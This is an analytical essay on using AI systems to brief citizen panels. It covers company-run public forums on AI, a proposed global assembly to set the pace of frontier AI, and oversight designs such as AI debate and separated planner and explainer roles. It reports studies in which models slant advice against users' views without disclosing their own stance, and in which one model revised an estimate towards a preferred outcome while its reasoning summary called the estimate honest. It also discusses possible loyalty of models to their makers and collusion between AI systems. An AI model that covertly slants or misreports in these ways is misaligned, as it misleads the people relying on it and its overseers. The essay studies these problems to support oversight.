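Other slants come from training. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) gave six models 220 questions with no correct answer, including some about how much authority AI systems should have. They first made each model choose a side. Then, in a separate conversation, a user who leaned one way asked for help thinking the question through. When the user leaned against the model's choice, 46% of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly, compared with 16% when the user leaned towards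 it. In 85% of the critical replies, the model did not disclose that it had a view.

Yet all six models could argue strongly for either side when asked. Organisers who tested a briefer by requesting the best case for and against the hospital plan would probably see balanced arguments, but residents who asked it for advice could still get a slanted answer. The slant also varied a lot between models. On public policy, three mostly followed the user's position, two usually gave no verdict, and Grok 4.6 tended to promote its own position. Pradhan and colleagues attribute these differences to training, whether or not the developers intended them.

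It is much less clear whether any model favours its maker because of its own aims. Finke and Casper consider this possibility, but also that companies may deliberately train for loyalty, or that the loyalty may be a side effect of something else, such as training on text written by employees. They can't distinguish between these three explanations with their data.

The most suggestive behaviour comes from a test in which Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned that an answer on one side of a threshold would send money to a good cause. An unbiased model would land on that side half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 started from 54 million spots and kept revising its assumptions until it reached 36 million, below the 40 million threshold. A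 summary of its reasoning described the estimate as honest.

This looks like working towards an outcome, although the researchers don't claim that the models would pursue the same values in other settings. It also involves no company interest. A model that has learned to prefer saving lives might skew its forecasts in favour of a hospital plan intended to save lives, even if its maker had nothing to gain.

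In July 2025, Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's posts on X before answering a question about Israel and Gaza. An instruction, a habit from training or an inference about whose opinion mattered could each explain this. Finke and Casper later gave a newer model, Grok 4.3, a blog post about the incident and asked how they should change their dealings with xAI. It answered "No changes needed" and counted xAI's response in the company's favour. They chose this answer because it was especially favourable, so it isn't typical.

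### Human experts are biased too

Replacing an AI briefer with a human one doesn't remove the problem, because human experts and sponsors also select and frame what a panel hears. The French climate convention gave a ministry's speaker ten times as long to speak as a think tank's, and in Spada and Vreeland's experiment, human moderators moved students' votes by about 20 percentage points. A health minister or a hospital's chief executive would also have to choose five facts out of ten, with a budget or a career at stake.

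AI may be the stronger persuader, though. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues and averaged eight hours of paid preparation. The models moved people's opinions 4.6 percentage points further. Their advantage seems to come from producing more text. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the models' averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly. A model limited to human length and speed only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. These were text conversations, and an expert who talks to a panel in person may do better.

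One AI system can also brief every panel at once. Suppose 20 regions hold panels on similar hospital plans, each with its own human briefer, and each briefer's bias typically moves support by 10 points in a random direction. Most of this would cancel out in the average across the 20 panels, leaving a typical error of about 2 points. If one AI system with a bias of the same size briefed all 20, the typical error would still be 10 points. Real human biases cancel less than this, because doctors or officials often share a background and an outlook, but they still vary more than the biases of identical copies of one model.

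An AI briefer can also privately tailor what it says to each person. A speaker in front of the whole panel has to give everyone the same five consequences. A chatbot could give each of the 100 residents four benefits and whichever drawback that resident minds least. If each of the four drawbacks went to 25 residents, all ten consequences would come up somewhere in the panel, so a check for full coverage would find nothing missing. Only a count would show that each benefit came up about 67 times on average and each drawback 25 times.

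Residents could expose some of this by comparing what the chatbot told them, which is a good reason to have them discuss it. The small effects of personalisation in experiments are only partly reassuring, because those experiments mostly used familiar political issues, where people may already know the main arguments on both sides. Few residents would know the hospital plan's drawbacks.

An AI briefer is easier to check than a person in one respect. Organisers can save every chatbot conversation and put the same question to the system a thousand times, posing as a nurse, a parent or an opponent of the plan, whereas nobody can rerun a minister's presentation for a different audience. Organisers would have to test the exact version that residents use, with the same instructions and surrounding software.

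## Who convenes the panel: company forums and a proposed independent assembly

Testing a briefer requires money and someone who wants to know the result. Both usually depend on the convener, which chooses the question and often the briefer. A convener that also has the power to act on the panel's verdict can adopt the parts it likes and set aside the rest.

AI companies have been asking the public about AI since at least 2023. In most of these exercises the company was also the planner, because people were judging its products or the rules it had written for those products. It's as if the firm selling the hospital system had offered to pay for the region's panel, host it and take its advice seriously.

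### What Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI asked

Meta's first forum, in 2022, was about cyberbullying in virtual reality. It had nearly 6,500 participants from 32 countries, according to *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, an August 2026 essay by Hélène Landemore. Landemore is a political theorist at Yale who designs citizens' assemblies on technology, so she has a stake in the subject.

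Meta's 2023 Community Forum turned to the topic of generative AI, with participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. DeliberationBench took its chatbot questions from this forum. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran the forum as a deliberative poll and analysed the answers, and Meta decided what to do about them.

This arrangement is much better than a company surveying its own users, because the people counting the answers had an academic reputation to protect. But the agenda suited Meta, because asking how chatbots should behave assumes that companies will keep offering them. Meta reported that majorities in every country would let chatbots draw on a user's past conversations and seem human, as long as users were informed. The participants may well have been right, but their answer was probably among the least costly Meta could have received.

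Other conveners ask different questions. Tech Policy Press' *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* reports that most participants in a public assembly in the United States wanted government agencies and the courts, not developers, to decide who should be responsible when AI causes harm. A company has little reason to ask its own forum the same question, although it could.

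Anthropic's 2023 experiment went further, because it used the public's answers to train a model. Anthropic trains its models partly on a constitution, a written set of principles for how they should behave. Working with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, it asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, using Polis. They produced 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. On average, each participant voted on fewer than 40 statements, or about 3% of the total. Nobody briefed the participants and they didn't talk to each other, so the exercise was closer to a survey than to a citizen panel.

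Anthropic's researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions suitable for training. About half of the resulting principles overlapped with the company's own. The researchers trained one model on each constitution and compared the two models. The one trained on the public's constitution gave less biased outputs in some areas, which Landemore takes as evidence that public input can improve a model as well as make it more legitimate. That reading is fair, but this one experiment doesn't show that the public was wiser in general, since the researchers' editing may also have contributed.

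OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme funded ten outside teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to design and build prototypes for collecting public views. Landemore advised the programme. One team came from vTaiwan, a Taiwanese network for public consultation. *Recursive Public*, vTaiwan's report, observes that AI companies' calls for outside input go beyond risk and safety to "questions of legitimacy and liability".

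OpenAI also asked for advice directly. In a transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba asks Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, where public deliberation works and where it fails. Tang recommends assemblies of randomly selected people as one of three methods to use together. In a second ministry transcript, Tang discusses a survey of about 1,000 Americans by OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project, and summarizes it as showing that nobody wanted OpenAI to keep adjusting one model for everyone behind closed doors.

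The companies gave up different parts of the process:

| | Meta's 2023 forum | Anthropic's 2023 constitution | OpenAI's 2023 grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the questions | Meta and Stanford | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, with statements from participants | The ten teams, within OpenAI's brief |
| Who briefed participants | Stanford's materials and invited experts | Nobody | Each team |
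| Who processed the answers | Stanford | Polis, then Anthropic's researchers | Each team |
| Who decided what to adopt | Meta | Anthropic | OpenAI |

Only the last row is the same throughout.

### What became of the answers

When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it added a principle on disability rights to the model's constitution and credited the public-input research. In January 2026 it published a new constitution. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote it with input from the model itself and a few outside experts, without asking the tens of millions of people who use the model.

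There may be decent reasons for that. A thousand people voting on one-line statements can't easily write a long, coherent document. But Anthropic could still have shown a draft to a panel and asked what was missing. By then it had shown that it could consult people on a huge scale. In one week in 2025, an AI interviewer asked nearly 81,000 Claude users, in 159 countries and 70 languages, how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. But the interviews gave users no vote on any rule, and they left out everyone who avoids Claude, including people who avoid it because they object to it.

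Landemore writes that OpenAI's grants never led to anything close to what the company's reach could support. OpenAI did return to the idea in August 2025, when it reported comparing the views of about 1,000 people around the world with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI found that the participants mostly agreed with the document, and it changed some passages where they didn't, with its own staff choosing the changes.

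Meta continued holding forums the longest, with later ones run with Stanford on AI agents and wearables. Landemore still describes Meta's forums on AI as one-off pilots and wants a standing institution to replace them. Stanford's lab has also organised a forum on AI agents with several companies, including Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal. Having several sponsors makes it harder for one of them to steer the agenda towards its own product. It does less to counter the interest that companies building or selling agents share in people accepting them.

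*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) proposes a framework for evaluating efforts like these. For a company forum, I would look first at what the company promised before it saw the results. -->

A company can promise in advance to respond publicly to every recommendation, or to adopt any recommendation with 75% support unless it gives reasons for refusing. Either promise makes it harder for the company to pick out only the convenient findings afterwards.

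Public bodies face a similar problem. Snohomish County, in Washington State, asked 40 residents chosen by lottery how the county should use AI. They met over three weekends and put in more than 1,000 hours in total. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. The county, too, was judging its own plans, and it can ignore the advice. But unlike Claude's users, who have no vote at Anthropic, residents can vote county officials out.

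### The case for letting companies convene

Landemore knows these weaknesses and still wants the companies to go first. Her reason is time. She would prefer assemblies in as many countries as possible, leading to a global one, but she doubts that there are years to spare. Her August plan therefore has three tiers:

1. Within months, AI models consult a large part of humanity about what AI should do and never do, and draft an interim "constitution" for AI.
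2. People discuss the draft with each other online, with AI facilitators, and correct it.
3. Local and national citizens' assemblies, ideally combined with referendums, feed into a global assembly that can ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

Only a few organisations reach enough people to run the first tier. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, Meta reports about as many for Meta AI, and Gemini has more than 900 million. No government or broadcaster has ever had two-way contact with so many people at once. Landemore argues that if time runs out before the process is finished, the world will at least have the first draft.

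The better argument for company involvement, to my mind the decisive one where it applies, is the power to act. -->

Anthropic could retrain a model on the public's principles and measure what changed, which no outside assembly could have done. A company can also put a rule into effect in weeks, while a parliament might take years.

Landemore concedes to her critics that chatbot users don't represent humanity and that the document would therefore have limited legitimacy. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions for men, and that later generations corrected them instead of voiding them. The comparison is a bit generous, because those corrections took a century or more, and she proposed her plan because there may not be that much time.

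She also accepts that the models doing the summarising aren't neutral. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 models with survey respondents in 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and some models came out as more secular or individualist than any society. Her partial remedy is to have several models debate the draft, which would leave a record of the positions they took and abandoned, though a few companies would still control all the models.

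The finished constitution would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments violate daily but still face some consequences for violating. She wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly so that the companies don't end up owning the process they started.

### Pacing the frontier as a stag hunt

Landemore and Tang do not want AI companies to convene deliberations on how fast those companies may develop AI. Companies can live with many answers to the broad question of what AI is for, but an answer about speed could stop them from doing what they had planned for next year.

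On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement of AI models and promised independent evaluators continuing access to the company's systems, much like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise within hours, and Elon Musk said Amodei was right. Eleven days later, Landemore and Tang (2026) argued in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that the race will continue despite this apparent agreement, because each lab fears the others and the United States and China fear each other. American labs and officials use the race with China as their main argument against binding rules at home.

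Landemore and Tang think this race is a stag hunt, a game named after a parable of Rousseau's. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, which is a smaller but certain meal, and then the stag escapes. All the hunters would rather share the stag, but one who expects the others to leave will take the hare. Many people would instead call the race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

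Some invented payoffs show the difference. Suppose a lab values the outcomes like this:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Lab races | 3 | 2 |

If the rival slows down, the lab does best by slowing down too (4 against 3). If the rival races, the lab does best by racing (2 against 0). Its best choice therefore depends on what it expects the rival to do. If the rival slows down with probability p, slowing down is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Slowing down is better only when p is above two thirds.

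The two-thirds threshold is harder to reach with more players. If there are five labs and one defector is enough to make cooperation fail, each lab needs all four rivals to hold back. If a lab is 90% sure of each rival, and the rivals choose independently, the chance that all four hold back is 0.9 to the fourth power, or about 66%. This is just below the threshold, so the lab races, even though it trusts every rival fairly well and would rather slow down. If it is 95% sure of each rival, the chance rises to 81% and the lab slows down.

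Hunters who can see each other at their posts have no reason to leave, which is why Landemore and Tang put so much weight on assurance. They say it requires verification and a witness that every party finds credible. The promised evaluators are a start on verification. But the labs engage them and define the risk thresholds they apply, so their word won't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government.

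The argument depends on the 3 in the table. If a lab or a government thinks racing alone is worth 5, because the winner takes everything, racing is better whatever the others do. A trusted witness would not help, and might tell the racer exactly when its rivals had fallen behind. President Trump seems to see it this way. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes him rejecting a slowdown because "whoever wins AI, wins".

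Landemore and Tang reply that a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. If that is true, the payoff of 5 is wrong, and a party that came to believe this would be back in a stag hunt. The parties therefore need to agree on how dangerous racing is as well as trust each other, and verifying that a rival has slowed down doesn't show how dangerous racing is.

Penalties could also change the payoffs. Landemore suggests in her August essay that those who reject the global constitution might lose access to joint safety research or favourable chip supplies. In the example, any penalty worth more than one point would turn the race back into a stag hunt. But the countries and companies with the most chips are also the ones racing.

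### What a global assembly could decide

Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both frontier labs and national governments. In an earlier proposal, *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern AI*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) suggested that the United Nations commission an assembly that others would design. According to Democracy Without Borders, Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas have also suggested supplementing or replacing OpenAI's appointed board with a worldwide citizens' assembly. That assembly would have had real power over only one company, but solving the coordination problem requires all of them to cooperate.

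The assembly would come after two arrangements that AI companies have already begun. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports that the heads of the leading companies signed a voluntary White House accord in late September that lets them meet to set safety standards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also building a body to coordinate testing and incident reports. They modelled it on the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves, but a federal agency oversees that organisation, and the labs' body has no similar oversight. Neither arrangement gives the public a seat.

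Polls already give a fairly clear picture of Americans' general view on the pace of AI development. Hendrix reports that in five national polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, though each poll worded the question differently. Austin cites a poll in which 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. An assembly would be more useful for working out how much to slow down, which systems to include and what to give up in return. Frazier (2026), introducing an interview with Tang in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, notes that polls give only broad indications of how people would judge particular proposals.

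The pace of AI development is also too broad a question to put to an assembly. In SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang compares AI tools to means of transport, from bicycles to rockets. Tang would let translation and other tools known to be safe keep accelerating, and would shift computing power to them from systems that nobody understands. An assembly that could vote only for faster or slower development could not choose this. Someone has to divide the question beforehand, so whoever sets the agenda still has power even when the convener has no product to sell.

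*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post from August 2026, argues that assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will bear. Neither task normally requires members to diagnose an urgent technical failure. This suggests that the assembly should set the acceptable risk in advance and evaluators should report when a lab exceeds it. Setting the limit in advance would also help with speed, because an ordinary assembly takes about four months to set up. A particular model may be obsolete by then, but a rule about acceptable risk should last longer.

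Independence doesn't guarantee that the parties will trust the result. If a worldwide lottery allocated seats by population, an assembly of 100 would have about 18 members from India, 17 from China and 4 from the United States. The US government might dismiss its verdict on American companies, and might also doubt that the Chinese members could speak freely. Giving more seats to the countries that build the technology would please their governments but make the assembly less representative of everyone else.

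Some critics doubt that a temporary assembly is the right institution. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics*, which names Landemore as a leading advocate of lotteries and deliberation, objects that research on AI and democracy focuses too much on them. It argues for studying enduring publics and how they shape collective behaviour. This matters for pacing AI development because labs would have to keep to a limit for years. Unions, campaign groups and voters could still protest if a company broke the limit after the assembly had reported and disbanded.

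Others are trying to get citizens into existing institutions. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly, wants local assemblies and global deliberation to become part of international AI governance. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the United Nations' next Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Working through these institutions gives up some independence from governments but makes governments more likely to listen. In *Who is the public?*, Dai (2026) starts from the complaint that decision makers typically don't listen. She would turn people's experiences with AI into evaluations of the models, because evaluations do influence important decisions.

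### Who would brief it

An assembly independent of labs and governments still has to rely on them for most of the evidence about AI. Whether a six-month delay would make anyone safer depends partly on how fast unreleased models are improving, how often they misbehave in testing and what the lab would do with the time. Outsiders learn these things mainly from the labs.

Keeping company staff out of the room wouldn't solve this. Suppose a lab reports that its newest model failed 2 of 200 safety tests, and a scrupulous professor with no stake in the outcome passes the figure on to the assembly. The figure is true, but the lab chose the 200 tests and may have dropped 50 others that the model kept failing. The professor would have to know those tests existed to ask about them.

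The evaluators with employee-like access are the most promising briefers because they could find the missing 50. The assembly, or whoever convenes it, would need to appoint and pay them and let assembly members set some of the evaluators' questions. Otherwise, Landemore and Tang's objection to lab-engaged evaluators as witnesses applies equally to them as briefers.

The labs' models would be hard to avoid too. A global assembly would need explanations in dozens of languages, at several levels of difficulty and at any hour, which few human experts can offer. Anthropic's interviewer has already worked in 70 languages. But the models would be briefing members on whether their own makers should slow down. In the investment test by Betley and colleagues, Claude's forecasts favoured Anthropic, and an assembly on pacing would ask for much the same kind of forecast.

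Landemore's own essay is a small example of how ordinary this help has become. According to an editor's note, she used Claude to brainstorm how the parts of her deliberative process would fit together and to test some of her claims. *Noema*, which published the essay, checked the facts by hand, and nothing suggests that Claude biased the plan. Still, she used an Anthropic model to help develop a plan that gives Anthropic a leading role, and readers know this only because the magazine discloses such uses of AI.

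Her August plan deals with bias mainly at the drafting stage, where people in the second and third tiers correct what the models wrote. It leaves open who would brief those people. On the *Scaling Laws* podcast in October (Landemore, 2026), she and her host name representation, expertise and platform power as hard questions for the proposal, and the choice of briefer involves all three.

Secrecy makes the choice even harder. Tang wants every check on AI to be open and verifiable. But a lab's most useful evidence may also help a competitor catch up or a criminal misuse a model, and assembly members from dozens of countries couldn't all keep it secret. The evaluators might have to study it in private and tell the assembly only their conclusions. Members could then vote on how much risk to accept, but they would have to trust the evaluators' estimate of the risk.

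## Competing briefers and separating the planner from the explainer

An assembly that can't see the evidence has more reason to trust an evaluator's estimate if a rival with the same access has looked for mistakes and found none. AI safety researchers have developed this idea in two ways. One gives planning, criticism and execution to separate AI systems, and the other has two AI systems argue in front of a judge who knows less than either.

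### Drexler's open agency

People often picture an advanced AI as a single agent that makes its plans in private and then carries them out. Eric Drexler, a researcher who has long written about powerful technologies, proposes an "open agency" instead, which works more like a large construction project:

1. People set a goal and a budget, and several AI models each write plans.
2. Other models criticise and compare the plans.
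3. People choose a plan.
4. Specialised systems carry out limited tasks, each with its own budget and schedule.
5. Independent monitors check the results, and people revise the plan.

Most plans are discarded, and no system has to defend the plan it produced. Drexler argues that merging planning, decisions, execution, reporting and auditing into one opaque process would have significant drawbacks and little benefit.

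A citizen panel fits at the third step. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler has people choose between plans while AI systems point out problems and clarify trade-offs. He doesn't specify which people, so a panel is one of several candidates.

The hospital panel has only one plan to judge, so it loses much of the benefit of the first step. The region could ask a second developer's model for a rival plan. This would give residents a real choice, and the second model could use its analysis of the same hospitals to identify weaknesses in the first plan.

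The panel could also take part in the fifth step. Residents might approve only the first three years of the plan and meet again once they had actual waiting times to review, so they would depend less on forecasts. But this doesn't help with changes that are hard to undo, such as letting the nurses who now do triage retire without replacing them.

The planner's interest in approval is one reason to have another system explain the plan. Another is that a planner repeats its own mistakes. If it overestimated how fast the hospitals can train technicians, it will probably give residents the same estimate, whereas a separate system might notice the error. Drexler's proposal separates roles, so one model could in principle fill several. A panel, however, needs a different model to explain the plan, because a second copy of the planner's model is likely to make the same mistakes.

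In an online comment, Drexler argues that people need to be able to understand a proposal but have less need to understand the process that produced it. On this view, the planner should write up the plan with its assumptions and sources, and a separate explainer should be able to explain the plan from that document alone. If it can't, the document is inadequate, and Drexler considers poorly explained plans good candidates for rejection.

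This test is useful, but a panel needs to know more about the process than Drexler suggests. If the planner considered keeping human triage and rejected it, a reader of the finished plan might never find out. The region should therefore also require a list of rejected alternatives, and a rival plan would help show whether the list was complete.

### How a debate between AI systems works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't answer themselves. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and one system's win is the other's loss.

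The method depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater recommends Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to know about passports beforehand, because each debater has a reason to bring up what the other leaves out.

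A debate can also reduce a large question to a small one. Suppose an advocate of the hospital plan adds up 1,000 budget lines to get the region's current spending on tasks that AI would take over. A critic knows the total is wrong, but no resident can check every line. The critic asks for subtotals for the first 500 lines and the last 500. At least one subtotal must also be wrong, so the critic picks a wrong one and asks the advocate to split it again. After ten rounds they are arguing about a single line, which a resident can check against the hospital's accounts. Irving and colleagues use the same procedure to count prime numbers.

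In theory, a judge who can solve only fairly easy problems alone could settle any problem in a class called PSPACE by watching perfect debaters. This class includes problems that would take an astronomical number of steps to solve directly, as long as they don't need too much memory. The original argument assumed that the honest debater could also carry out an astronomical number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs far fewer, even if the dishonest one uses that many. These mathematical results don't show that a resident could follow the debate.

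Irving and colleagues ran one small experiment in which software played the judge and both debaters. The judge had to recognise a handwritten digit from only six pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, it was right 59% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing them, accuracy rose to 74%, and to 89% if the liar had to name a digit at the start and stick to it. A panel could copy this rule by making both sides put their main claims in writing before residents ask questions.

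### How a false claim can survive

Irving and colleagues acknowledged that debate might fail in several ways. A judge may believe whatever fits their existing opinion. If the debaters are unequal, one may tell lies the other can't expose. The judge may also lose track of a long argument even if each step is simple.

Another problem, which *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) raises as a possibility for harder questions, is an argument so tangled that even an honest opponent can't find the flaw. The paper also drops the original proposal's rule that a debater caught in a lie automatically loses. Dropping it seems right for a citizen panel, since one false statement by a critic doesn't make the plan good.

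Debate also works badly when nobody can check the disputed fact. Irving and colleagues compare this to arguing about whether a coin landed on heads when nobody will ever reveal the coin. A forecast of waiting times in year nine poses much the same problem, because nobody can check it while the panel is sitting.

Long forecasts have another weakness. Suppose the hospital plan depends on one assumption a year for 15 years, and each has an independent 90% chance of holding. A critic who attacks any single assumption will look unreasonable, because it probably will hold. But the chance that all 15 hold is about 21% (0.9^15). Irving and colleagues describe a similar trick, in which a dishonest debater describes a series of individually plausible events that are very unlikely to happen together. They didn't have a general solution, but they suggested that debaters state their confidence in each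 point. That would help, especially if advocates also had to state their confidence in the whole plan.

They also want judges to reward a debater who successfully argues that nobody can know the answer. The hospital panel should adopt this rule, but with some care, because the debate is useless if "nobody can know" always wins.

### Experiments with human judges

Most experiments compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. The judge can usually question this adviser.

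Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had human judges answer questions about science-fiction stories they couldn't read. The AI debaters, running on GPT-4 Turbo, could read the stories, and software marked whether their quotations were genuine. This setup is a fair model of a resident facing a plan too long to read. Earlier experiments with one or two turns of debate had found no significant benefit, but these debates had three rounds and helped the judges a lot.

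Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the AI systems were, this time with an AI judge. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made it less accurate. If this holds for people, the case for a second briefer gets stronger as models improve.

People already have opinions about real plans, though, which they didn't have about these stories. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested 121 claims about COVID-19 on 68 people, half with mainstream views of the pandemic and half sceptics. The AI systems ran on GPT-4o and could cite scientific sources. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used ten unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft, and recruited roughly equal numbers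 of people with correct and incorrect general beliefs about them. Their debaters ran on Claude Opus 4.5, a much newer model.

| Judges' accuracy | With no help | With one adviser | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, hidden stories | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 claims | 61.4% (adviser group), 63.2% (debate group) | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues, unfamiliar science | 51.3% (adviser group), 41.3% (debate group) | 48.8% | 57.6% |

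Each question had two answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Debate did better in all three experiments, but its advantage was smaller in the two where people already had beliefs about the questions.

The 2026 result is also weaker than it looks. The debate group improved by 16 points, but it started well below the level of guessing, and people with mistaken beliefs would have improved just by becoming unsure. The final figures for debate and the single adviser differ by only nine points, which could easily be chance with roughly 80 or 90 people in each group.

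Rahman and colleagues have better evidence that debate works better than a single adviser, by 10 points overall. Most of this gain came from people with mainstream views. Among sceptics it was under 5 points and not statistically significant. The main benefit of debate was that fewer people abandoned a right answer. When a single adviser argued for the wrong answer to people who had started with the right one, only 49% of them still had it right at the end.

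But the adviser in these experiments was wrong half the time, and a panel would hope for a better one. Based on Rahman and colleagues' breakdown of the results, judges were right in about 84% of sessions in which the adviser argued for the truth and 37% of those in which it didn't. An adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would therefore have served these judges better than the debate did. Debate is best understood as insurance against a bad briefer, which the hospital panel needs because its members can't tell how often their briefer is right.

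Carro and colleagues also combined judges' separate answers by majority vote, or by a vote that gave more weight to confident judges, which raised accuracy from 46% to 65%. Letting judges discuss the question for a few minutes after the debate did not improve accuracy (63% before and 62% after). A panel could vote privately on disputed facts before its discussion, and save the discussion for deciding what the facts mean for the region.

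Replacing the residents with AI judges would be a mistake. In the same experiments, debate made GPT-5.2 more accurate but seemed to make Claude Sonnet 4 less accurate, although the decline could be due to chance.

### Facts, values and shared slants

The questions in these experiments had correct answers, but a panel has to decide whether shorter waits are worth losing a doctor to complain to, and neither side of that debate is lying. The argument that lies are easier to refute than to defend doesn't apply, so the more persuasive debater may win.

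In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four language models debate 145 questions without right answers (moral dilemmas and matters of opinion), with another AI model as judge. The models were more persuasive when they defended the side they had favoured beforehand. When they could choose a side, they tended to pick the one that suited the judge's described personality. When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured whichever spoke second.

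These results may not carry over to human judges, but each suggests a precaution. Organisers should assign the sides, keep residents' opinions from the debaters, and vary which side speaks last. They could also have each model argue both sides with different small groups, to see whether it argues better for the plan than against it.

A debate can't determine who is right on questions of value, but it is still useful for them because it brings out considerations that one briefer might omit. Organisers should separate factual questions from value questions in advance, ask for a verdict on the factual ones, and treat the rest as material for the residents' own discussion. They also need more than two positions, so that the debate doesn't leave out the compromise in which AI schedules beds and clinicians keep control of triage.

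Competing models may also share a slant. Earlier experiments found that models from different companies influence people in similar ways. In the 2025 debate experiments, all four models ranked certain moral rules alike, for example by consistently putting obeying the law above keeping a promise.

This makes agreement between models weak evidence. Suppose each of two models has a 20% chance of missing a serious drawback of the hospital plan. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it only 4% of the time. But if a shared cause, such as a lack of text about hospitals run this way, accounts for 15 of those 20 percentage points, both miss it about 15% of the time, and the second model adds little.

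Drexler proposes reducing the risk of collusion between AI systems by giving them opposing roles and different training, and by restricting communication between them. These measures are sensible, but two models can omit the same drawback without colluding. A panel also needs human critics, such as nurses, patients' groups and engineers who have seen automated systems fail, because their knowledge comes from other sources.

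### A design for the hospital plan

The region could combine these ideas as follows:

1. **The planner files its evidence.** It hands over the plan, its assumptions, its sources and the alternatives it rejected. It answers later questions only in writing, and everyone can read the answers. It never talks to residents privately.
2. **People approve a common briefing.** A small group that includes a clinician, a health economist, a patients' representative and a critic of the plan agrees on a text that every resident receives.
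3. **Two models argue.** An advocate and a critic from different developers, neither of them the planner's, commit to their main claims in writing. They then answer residents' questions side by side, with software checking their quotations from the plan.
4. **The organisers log every answer.** Independent reviewers read a sample, and corrections go to all residents, including those who never asked.
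5. **Parallel panels hear different briefers.** A lottery assigns residents to the panels, so that the panels differ only by chance before the briefing starts.

The common briefing comes first because a debate covers only what the debaters choose to raise. The briefing also gives the models something to work from. Tessler and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, an AI "expert on tap" that draws on balanced information people have vetted in advance. They warn that one-to-one conversations that build rapport increase the risk of manipulation, so residents should put most of their questions to the two models in small groups.

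For the fifth step, each panel would need a different pair of models, or one panel could have the AI pair while the other has human experts. In either case, "the briefer" means the whole team that answers the panel's questions.

### Estimating the briefer's effect

Suppose two panels of 100 residents receive a common briefing but hear different briefers. In the first panel 70% approve the plan, and in the second 45% do. Under a simple majority rule, the choice of briefer has decided the outcome.

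The 25-point gap is an estimate of the difference between the briefers' effects, but chance also contributes to it, because the lottery may have put more supporters in one panel. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance difference. For two separate groups of 100 it is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 100 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 100) ≈ 0.068,

or 6.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about twice that far on each side, so the difference between the briefers would be somewhere from 12 to 38 points. If the briefers had the same effect, a gap of 25 points or more would occur less than once in a thousand trials.

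This calculation assumes that the 200 residents respond independently, but members of a panel influence each other, as they did in the Turku experiment. One eloquent nurse could swing 15 votes. Carro and colleagues adjusted their tests for this reason when judges had talked in the same room.

Suppose that panels with the same briefer would typically land 10 points above or below their average because of who happened to speak. Each panel adds that much uncertainty, and the standard error becomes

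√(0.068² + 0.10² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.157.

The interval now runs from −6 to 56 points, so two panels can't establish that the briefers differed, even with a 25-point gap.

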